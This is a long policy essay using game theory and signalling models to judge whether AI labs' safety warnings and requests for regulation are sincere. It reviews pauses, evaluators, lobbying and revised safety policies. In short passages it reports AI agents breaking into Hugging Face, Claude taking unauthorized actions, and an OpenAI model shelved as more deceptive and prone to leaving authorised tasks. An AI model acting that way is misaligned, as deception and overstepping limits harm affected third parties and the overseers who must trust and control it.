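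If a lab cannot slow down by itself, its call for regulation is a request for help, and the comparison with hostage-taking loses much of its force. If it could slow down now, "we will stop if others stop" is an excuse for carrying on. Nobody has the numbers to settle which is true, but models can show what conditions would prevent a lab from slowing down alone.

In a 2016 model, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can weaken developers' incentive to be safe. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), Han and colleagues found that voluntary commitments worked well in every short race they modelled, provided someone punished developers who broke them.

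### When racing pays whatever the rival does

The labs' defence is usually described as a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, works out when that description is correct. It models two countries, such as the United States and China, racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks.

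Each country either develops AGI at a normal pace or accelerates by moving resources away from safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If either accelerates, both also pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

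(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.2, that gain is 24. With a cost of 10, each country gets 60 if both keep to a normal pace, but either could get 74 by accelerating alone. If its rival accelerates, a country gets 26 by holding back and 50 by accelerating too. Both therefore accelerate, and each gets 50 instead of 60.

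With a cost of 40, accelerating alone yields only 44, so a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. If it expects its rival to accelerate, it prefers to accelerate, because that gives 20 and holding back gives −4. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both countries hold back and one where both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. Despite the report's title, its model is a stag hunt when the danger outweighs the advantage of accelerating, and a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

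In either case, a country whose rival accelerates should accelerate too. The model assumes that one country's acceleration imposes the whole of *c* on both, so a country that holds back gives up some of its chance of winning and gets no extra safety in return. The labs describe their own position in the same way. But the assumption is a strong one. If two accelerating countries are more dangerous than one, holding back adds some safety even when the rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change the countries' choices.

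A lab in a prisoner's dilemma can truthfully say that it would prefer everyone to slow down. But its promise to slow down if others do isn't credible by itself, because once its rivals slowed, it would gain by speeding up. Making the promise also carries little risk, because its rivals face the same temptation and won't accept the offer, and the lab can still win praise for making it. A law with penalties would remove the temptation, so a lab that asks for those penalties to apply to itself is asking for something that would make its promise credible.

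Abraham and colleagues also model a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier to sustain if careful development is profitable in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. A country that expects to win soon has little reason to fear later retaliation.

### When racing pays only if the rival races

An essay by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, argues that the race is a stag hunt if the danger is high enough. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, *D* the loss in a disaster, and *p* the chance that the winner loses control. If both sides pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. A side that builds while the other pauses gets, on average,

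(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.

Building alone is worse than pausing when this is less than 0, which happens once *p* exceeds

*W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below 10% and a stag hunt above it. The table uses *W* = 10, *D* = 90 and the essay's assumption that losing the race to a rival's controlled AI is as bad as winning is good. If both sides build, each has an even chance of winning.

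| Chance of disaster | Own choice | Payoff if the rival pauses | Payoff if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pause | 0 | −14 |
| 5% | Build | 5 | −4.5 |
| 20% | Pause | 0 | −26 |
| 20% | Build | −10 | −18 |

When the risk of disaster is 20%, a side will pause without any need for penalties if it trusts its rival to pause, but it will still build if it expects its rival to build. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival pauses is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*/*pD*. This threshold is about 81% when the risk of disaster is 12%, 44% when it is 20%, and 26% when it is 30%. Inspections are therefore most valuable just above the crossover, where each side needs to be almost sure that the other will pause.

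The harm from losing the race does not appear in the crossover formula, so fear of a Chinese victory cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Someone with that fear will, however, want more assurance that others will pause too before pausing.

The essay notes that Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Whether that places them above the crossover depends on how much they value winning. One reader replied that a powerful person might see fast progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. If such a person thought winning would be as good as disaster would be bad, their crossover would be 50%. The public would get a much smaller share of the winner's power and profits, so its crossover is probably far lower. A lab leader and a government can therefore agree on the danger and still be playing different games,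 which is a good reason not to leave the decision to the lab.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models races in which the winner takes nearly everything and any catastrophe falls on everyone. It finds that a higher risk doesn't deter developers, and even widens the range of conditions in which it is rational for them to deploy a dangerous system. Similarly, in the stag hunt, a side that is certain its rival will build does better to build at any risk short of 100%. The paper also finds that well-designed private liability would deter unsafe deployment. On that reasoning, a lab that blames the race for its haste and also wants immunity from lawsuits is asking Congress to remove one of the deterrents.

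Above the crossover, a lab that says "we will stop if others stop" is making a sincere promise, because it would have good reason to keep it. The lab also gains from anything that reassures the others. If it claimed to believe both its warnings and its offer, resistance to inspections would therefore be hard to explain.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

Labs can also choose how fast to build, and can react when a rival changes speed. Fudenberg and Koh model both in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (a full race), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1.

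As long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, a disaster could strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of the threshold. A firm's profit is proportional to

exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability),

where α is greater than β, so equal progress by both firms makes both richer.

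The paper compares two strategies. Under the racing strategy, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader picks the best moment to wait for it.

Which strategy can be an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value it actually has. The table gives the cutoffs and their values in one of the paper's examples, where α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½.

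| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibrium | "We will slow if others do" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing | A promise the firm would break |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | A sincere conditional promise |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1 | Pacing | The leader has reason to slow anyway |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they both race instead of both pacing. If the hazard is below this cutoff, they would rather race. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing alone. Slowing alone keeps the frontier safe until the rival catches up, and if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, that temporary safety is worth the lost lead even if the rival never slows. The leader then cannot truthfully say that slowing alone is pointless. If it told Congress so anyway, and wanted an exemption from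 state law before it would slow, its offer would start to look like pressure.

In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs. For each unit of current profit, two level firms can expect 0.4 in total from pacing together and about 0.345 from racing. But a firm with a small lead over a rival that always races can expect 0.3396 if it slows until the rival draws level and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races for a gain of only about 1.5%. With the same beliefs, the firm would pace if its rival also paced.

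Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. With a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is the only equilibrium in the example. If safety advanced at 0.7 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and pacing would become possible. Delay has the opposite effect. If safety has fallen far enough behind, waiting for it to catch up is no longer worthwhile, and even firms that were willing to slow down race. An offer to slow down may therefore hold only for a limited time.

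Firms can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one abandons it. Provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this works if and only if both prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. In this equilibrium, lab leaders who say they will race unless others slow are addressing the rival, which can prevent the race by pacing. They sometimes sound as if they are threatening the public, but they are not demanding anything from Congress.

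Secrecy weakens that arrangement. In a second version of the model, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys an AI system, after a fixed lag, so a firm that starts racing in secret builds a lead before anyone can respond. With the example's discount rate and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 of the time a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09 of that time. Embedded evaluators who reported on models still in training would shorten the lag. Amodei's request for them at every lab therefore fits a sincere wish to coordinate, and a lab hoping to cheat should dislike it.

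The model has only two firms, and they know exactly where the safety threshold is and how dangerous it is to cross. They can't speed up safety research by spending more on it. They care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and the authors note that firms which cared about the harm to society would find it easier to pace. The model leaves out government and investors demanding growth. The middle region has two equilibria, and the model doesn't establish that the firms would reach the better one.

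*Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, looks at why firms might fail to reach it. In its model, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes. If it is short, each firm is tempted to stop second, because it gains a little ground while it waits for proof that its rival has stopped. If each firm thinks the other is quite likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can even make things worse, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

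If every lab makes a conditional promise like Anthropic's in June, and means it, they may all wait forever for the others to slow down first. A law can end the wait by setting a date on which they all slow down at once.

OpenAI's charter contains an older promise of this kind. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the charter's commitment to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does. The promise constrains OpenAI very little, because the company could always decide that no rival was safety-conscious enough.

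### How much one lab can do

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article from her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well stay and hope to win.

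In a simple example, five equally matched labs compete for a prize of 100, with a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each of them 100. Each lab expects 0.8 × 100/5 − 20 = −4. If one lab leaves while the others carry on and the danger stays the same, it expects −20. Each lab therefore does worse by leaving alone, even though all five would be better off if nobody raced.

Unilateral action works better in the Chicago model than the labs' defence suggests. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita concluded that firms may support industry-wide rules because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". On this view, a call for regulation can be both self-interested and sincere. The model also favours having fewer competitors in some circumstances, which suits the largest labs. Advocates should therefore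 be more cautious about a lab's request for help in buying up rivals than about its request for a common limit on the pace of development.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate what one lab can achieve. Gan models three labs during the period when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human experts in every field. Many of the inputs are judgements from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, so the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

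| What the labs do | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common rule's pace | 69 months for that lab | 57% |
| A common rule limits the delay to 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule sets the pace that is best for the labs jointly | 69 months | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves 27% of what the strictest common rule would, which contradicts the claim that a single lab's exit would save nobody. But Gan's formulas imply that the lab's chance of winning the commercial prize drops from a third to about 1%, and that its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even after counting the lower risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, each lab's expected payoff more than triples. A lab in this position would have a strong selfish reason to want a law and a selfish reason not to restrain itself before the law passed.

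Gan also finds that labs would break a voluntary pledge to keep to the common pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful because the firms in their model can respond to cheating, whereas the labs in Gan's model choose one speed for the whole period. Whether real labs need a law or only good inspections therefore depends largely on how quickly they could detect and respond to cheating.

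The White House Accord sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't slow the race in Gan's model. If every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. An audit law from Congress might not slow the race either.

### Why the executives don't just agree

In June 2026 critics of the labs raised a much simpler objection, asking what stopped Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei from talking to one another, agreeing to pause and working out how to police the pause. All four fear AI and are rich and extremely capable, and one of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating alliances.

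Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that month that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause Anthropic had raised. In September, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported their claim that the executives' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If courts took the same view, asking for a law would be the legally safest way for labs to slow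 down together.

The legal obstacle is real, but it can be overcome. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were already sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models. They can evidently cooperate when they have a commercial reason to. But sharing information about copying carries much less legal risk than agreeing to hold back a product. Labs that want official reassurance may also have to wait, since the formal procedures for getting an opinion from the antitrust agencies often take months, according to the law and policy website Just Security.

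Anthropic has asked regulators to say what safety coordination they would permit, and Amodei wanted the government to mediate discussions between labs "or at least enable" them. An advocate can support that request without supporting a general exemption for the labs. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about the pace of research and safety standards from agreements about prices or output. If regulators permitted only agreements about research pace and safety, with outside evaluators present, the labs would have the permission they need to coordinate and little more.

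The difficulty of verifying a pause answers the critics better than antitrust law does. The four executives can promise each other to stop, but none of them can see what the others' companies are training. The labs could solve part of this problem by admitting the same evaluators, as Amodei has proposed. Until they do, each executive has to rely on the others' word, and Altman and Musk have quarrelled repeatedly over OpenAI.

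China is the hardest case, because an agreement among the four would not bind Chinese labs. Axios reported that American labs and officials feared giving up their lead to China, where models that anyone can download were closing the gap. This is a good argument against a long pause by American labs alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown shorter than their lead or against offering China a verified agreement. In the RAND model, cooperation becomes possible when both governments believe that the danger of rushing outweighs the advantage of being first, and each can check what the other is doing.

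### The race as a reason for weaker rules

Companies also use the race to argue for fewer rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He cites OpenAI's 2025 warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. OpenAI gave this warning in the same submission where it asked for relief from state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation that year, and supporters said America would lose to China without it.

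Abiri thinks the argument depends on three false promises. The first is that speed creates a lasting lead, but the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. The second is that removing rules speeds up innovation. Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and investors, and that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. In Abiri's view, it makes cyberattacks and attacks with biological weapons easier, and encourages governments to deploy systems that nobody can control.

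One weakness of the first reply is that a lead of a few months would matter a great deal if AI soon began to improve itself and the first country to reach that point stayed ahead permanently. The comparison with cars is also loose, since no carmaker expected a six-month lead to win its market permanently. But the third reply does not depend on how long a lead lasts. If both countries drop their safeguards to go faster, they may end up in more danger with neither any further ahead, as Abraham and colleagues found for two countries that both accelerate.

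Someone who accepts that no lab can safely slow down alone has a reason to support a common speed limit, shared evaluators and talks with China, because each makes it safer for a lab to hold back. Relief from state audits doesn't make holding back safer. It lets American labs go faster, gives Chinese labs a reason to do the same, and leaves each lab as exposed to its rivals as before. So when OpenAI cites China in asking for that relief, advocates can agree that the race is real and still ask Congress to refuse.

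## Are the warnings informative? Statements, interests and costly acts

A warning is informative only if the speaker is more likely to give it when it is true than when it is false, and a lab leader who profits from being believed might give it either way. OpenAI's warning about China and Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI would be more useful to Congress if the companies would have kept quiet about a small danger. Economists have modelled when listeners can learn from an interested speaker's words, and when they should look instead at what the speaker gives up.

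### Cheap talk

In cheap talk, the speaker gives up nothing by sending a message, and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, whose decision then affects them both. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a course at MIT, solves a simple version that fits an AI lab and Congress quite well.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the lab knows the true value. Congress wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger. The lab wants the rules 0.1 stricter than that, perhaps because stricter rules would hold back its rivals. If Congress believed any exact figure the lab reported, a lab that knew the danger was 0.5 would report 0.6. Congress would expect this, so exact figures can't be credible.

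A rougher message can be informative. Suppose the lab says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Congress responds with a strictness of 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A lab that knows the danger is 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to lie. Below 0.3 the lab prefers the first response, and above 0.3 the second. Congress therefore learns something from the word "high", although it can't tell 0.35 from 0.95. If the lab wanted rules stricter than Congress does by 0.25 or more, Congress would learn nothing from its message.

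If the lab wants rules 0.1 looser than Congress does, the dividing line moves to 0.7, and "high" means that the danger is in the top three-tenths of the scale. A warning is thus more informative when the speaker would rather avoid the rule it leads to. When Amodei says AI is dangerous and asks that the government be able to block Anthropic's own training, the rule probably goes against his commercial interest. The same warning deserves less weight when a leader uses it to support chip export controls or an exemption from state law.

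Biased speakers can also be honest about comparisons. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and earns the same whichever one the buyer takes. Saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller gains nothing by lying. Likewise, a lab that wants a testing law for selfish reasons may still be a fair guide to whether to test first for cyberattack or biological weapons risks, but a poor guide to how great the danger is overall.

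### Acts that cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how actions can convey information that words can't. Employers in the model can't tell productive workers, who are worth 2 to them, from less productive ones, who are worth 1. Schooling doesn't make anyone more productive, but each unit of it costs a productive worker 0.5 and a less productive worker 1.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A productive worker spends 0.75 on the schooling to earn an extra 1, which is worthwhile. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, so they don't get the schooling. If employers asked for only 0.8 units, both kinds of worker would get them, and employers couldn't use schooling to tell them apart.

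An act is a costly signal when a sincere speaker loses less by it than an insincere one does. Two labs might lose the same sales from a delay, but a leader who cares about safety also values the safety gained, so he loses less on balance. The act need not be useful in itself. Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied how a sender's ability to burn money in public changes what cheap talk can convey.

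Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives how much a leader's action should change an observer's belief that he is sincere. A sincere leader here is one who believes his warnings and wants to prevent the harm. Suppose the observer starts out 50% sure that the leader is sincere, and that 60% of sincere leaders and 10% of insincere ones would take some action. Seeing the leader take it raises the observer's confidence to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%, and seeing him pass up the chance lowers it to about 31%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that the size of the change depends heavily on how likely an insincere leader is to take the same action.

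| What the leader does | Sincere leaders who would | Insincere leaders who would | Chance of sincerity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of catastrophe | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Delays a model and expects to lose money | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Delays a model and expects a higher share price | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Drops a safety pledge | 50% | 90% | 36% |

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Real leaders may have mixed motives, and so may the supporters of a law. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard account of this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983. In Lee's retelling in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because legal shops competed with their moonshine. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to pass the law, but the Baptists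 gave the ban a moral case.

Suppose 100 people in a town buy legal alcohol on Sundays. After a ban on Sunday sales, 70 of them stay sober and 30 buy moonshine. The Baptists get most of what they wanted, the bootleggers gain 30 customers, and a politician who votes for the ban pleases both groups. Listeners can't tell the two groups apart by their speeches, because a bootlegger can also make religious arguments for the ban. But a bootlegger would oppose a law that sent police to look for stills.

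A company can sincerely fear the dangers of AI and also gain from regulation. Kahn (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. A mandatory test costing $10 million would take about 0.02% of that, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $50 million a year. Amodei could want the test because he fears his own models and still benefit from the burden on smaller competitors, though his proposed computing-power threshold would exempt most of them.

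### The case for suspicion

Karpf grants that Amodei believes what he says, but objects that the concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. He would rather see the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law, hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

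Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, accuses the executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just before a share sale that would make many worried Anthropic employees rich. He also doubts that the labs have a sustainable business, given their price war and competition from cheap Chinese models. A company without a sustainable business could benefit from both public excitement and protection from competitors.

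Anthropic's warnings appear to have come at convenient times for its business, but a lab's share price and the danger it describes both rise with the power of its models, so warnings and share sales would tend to coincide even if neither caused the other. When Anthropic raised the option of a pause in June, Futurism pointed out that it had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company, so a halt would lock in its lead. The Next Web observed that Anthropic held back its strongest model for safety reasons, yet released a version of it four days before filing to go public. OpenAI does not fit this pattern well. An editor's note on Stoller's essay records that Altman called an OpenAI share sale "ill-advised" in September, when he too was supporting a slowdown.

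Futurism quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus calling Anthropic's June post on self-improvement a "bait and switch", because the company had shown only faster coding under human control. His objection to the coding figures was reasonable, but the break-in at Hugging Face has since shown that AI agents can do serious things nobody asked them to do.

Kayser-Bril (2026) compares the labs with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. When scientists linked smoking to disease, tobacco companies asked for more research. He argues that AI companies instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. His best evidence is an open letter of March 2023 that called for a moratorium on new language models. None of the executives who signed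 it kept to it, and one of them, Musk, started his own AI company that year.

That letter was cheap talk in the strict sense. But Kayser-Bril also notes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe. If frightening people reliably helped companies escape regulation, older dangerous industries would probably have done it too.

Critics on the right worry more about competition. The Washington Examiner compares Amodei's plan to letting drug companies design an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reach the market. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn answered that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

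### Replies to the critics

Most large technology companies did not talk of catastrophe, which is good evidence against the charge that such talk is hype for AI. In 2023 Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every lab, so it would have gained from any fear that boosted demand. This evidence is weaker against the charge of regulatory capture, because Nvidia would lose from rules that limited its customers, while a leading lab might gain from them.

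The leaders' concern is also older than their companies. Amodei writes that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. When Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left this out and listed concerns such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity. An executive using the threat of extinction to win a licensing law would very likely have mentioned it. Still, what Altman and Amodei believed a decade ago is limited evidence of how they now weigh those beliefs against the high value of their companies.

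People with less to gain have given similar warnings. Coxon gave up his salary, and perhaps some shares, when he resigned from Anthropic weeks before its share sale. He gained attention, with more than 110 million views of his announcement by Stoller's count, but few people would choose that over a stake in Anthropic. His warning supports the lab leaders' claims about the danger, but he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly", which contradicts their claims about themselves.

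A third reply is that the rules would bind the companies that ask for them. A government with the power to block training could stop Anthropic's next model after the company had spent heavily on preparing it. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law at full strength, which would leave his own company exposed to lawsuits. But a company risks little by asking for rules that are unlikely to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The steps the labs took before any law required them are therefore better evidence.

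### Delays and waiting periods

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that this is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him on other "costly delays": Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of another model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work.

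The cost of the training delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have brought in. If that were 20% of revenue, a six-week delay would cost about $1.5 billion. But Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. For a company worth more than $1 trillion, that is a gain of more than $70 billion, which an insincere leader would also have welcomed.

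But the signal depends on the cost Anthropic expected, and Anthropic couldn't count on that rise. One morning's trading also doesn't show what investors thought of the delay, because some buyers may have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up very little by delaying. Another commenter replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a public deception. Evaluators inside the company could answer the question by reporting how the company used its chips during those weeks.

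The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2–3 days, though Lifland thinks the project's model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues. It suggests that Anthropic gave up little of its position in the race. It doesn't show that the delay was a sham, since Amodei's stated aim was to gain time for security and alignment work, and six weeks of such work could be valuable.

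Lifland thinks the 14-day wait before using new models for research would matter more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Anthropic would face this delay again with each new model. But it calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. The wait will be better evidence of sincerity if Anthropic keeps it the first time a rival pulls ahead.

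Pauses that follow an accident are less informative. Kahn reported that OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded similarly, moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams until they had met set criteria. Any company whose product had just broken into other people's computers would want to fix it, if only to keep its customers and avoid lawsuits. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions. A rule that a lab adopts in advance is more informative because it also applies when slowing down is inconvenient.

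OpenAI's most expensive act of restraint may have been shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI lost some sales, although it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

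Customers don't want a deceptive assistant either, so a company that cared only about profit might have shelved the model too. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted but that endangered everyone else. Anthropic's pause on general releases comes closer to that, because misuse filters mainly protect third parties, and paying customers tend to notice them only when the model refuses a request.

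### Evaluators inside the lab

Johnson names METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as the outsiders who now have "employee-like access" at Anthropic. In principle, granting such access is an excellent costly signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators would find a serious broken promise at 5% of sincere labs and 60% of insincere ones, and that a lab loses 10 if exposed but gains 3 from a reputation for openness. A sincere lab that grants access then loses 0.5 on average and an insincere one loses 6, so only the sincere lab grants it. But if labs could suppress nine out of ten bad reports, the average losses would fall to 0.05 and 0.6, and both kinds of lab would grant access.

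Karpf thinks the second case is closer to the truth. He asks who will pay the evaluators, and notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees working beside them would eventually apply to join the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and points out that bank supervisors have power only because the government requires banks to admit them. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it.

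A law could fix some of these serious problems with a voluntary scheme by letting evaluators publish without the lab's permission and preventing the lab from dismissing them. An insincere lab would have strong reason to oppose those two clauses, so whether a lab's lobbyists oppose them would be better evidence of its sincerity than the presence of evaluators.

### Lobbying and election money

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill. Amodei wrote to the state's governor that the benefits of the amended version "likely outweigh its costs", but the governor vetoed it. In 2025, by his own account, which Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also publicly fought the proposal to block state AI laws without any federal law to replace them. The proposal would have freed Anthropic from those laws along with everyone else, so a company that only wanted to avoid regulation would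 have kept quiet. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, and sometimes doesn't.

OpenAI's record fits its warnings less well. It opposed audit requirements in several states and, in spring 2026, supported an Illinois bill that would have limited its liability. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's November call for limits on superintelligence, had helped to fund Leading the Future, a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. When the committee launched in August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had more than $100 million. Its first target was Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Spending on this scale to defeat the sponsor of a modest safety law is hard to reconcile with believing that the danger is urgent, although someone could sincerely prefer one federal law to fifty state laws, which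 is the committee's stated aim.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That is a small sum for Anthropic, and a lab that hoped to burden its rivals would spend it just as readily as one that feared a catastrophe. Anthropic also refused to sign the July letter in defence of open-weight models, which The AI Daily Brief reported OpenAI joined after a short delay. The refusal is ambiguous too, because a lab would have declined whether it feared misuse or cheap competitors.

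### Rewritten safety policies

According to Futurism, earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model if it could not guarantee proper safeguards. The rewritten policy still requires delay in some circumstances, but only until the company has used up its lead. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's explanation of the change, describes the thinking behind such policies, which was that governments could more easily require safeguards that many developers had adopted, even if the original commitments were not ironclad.

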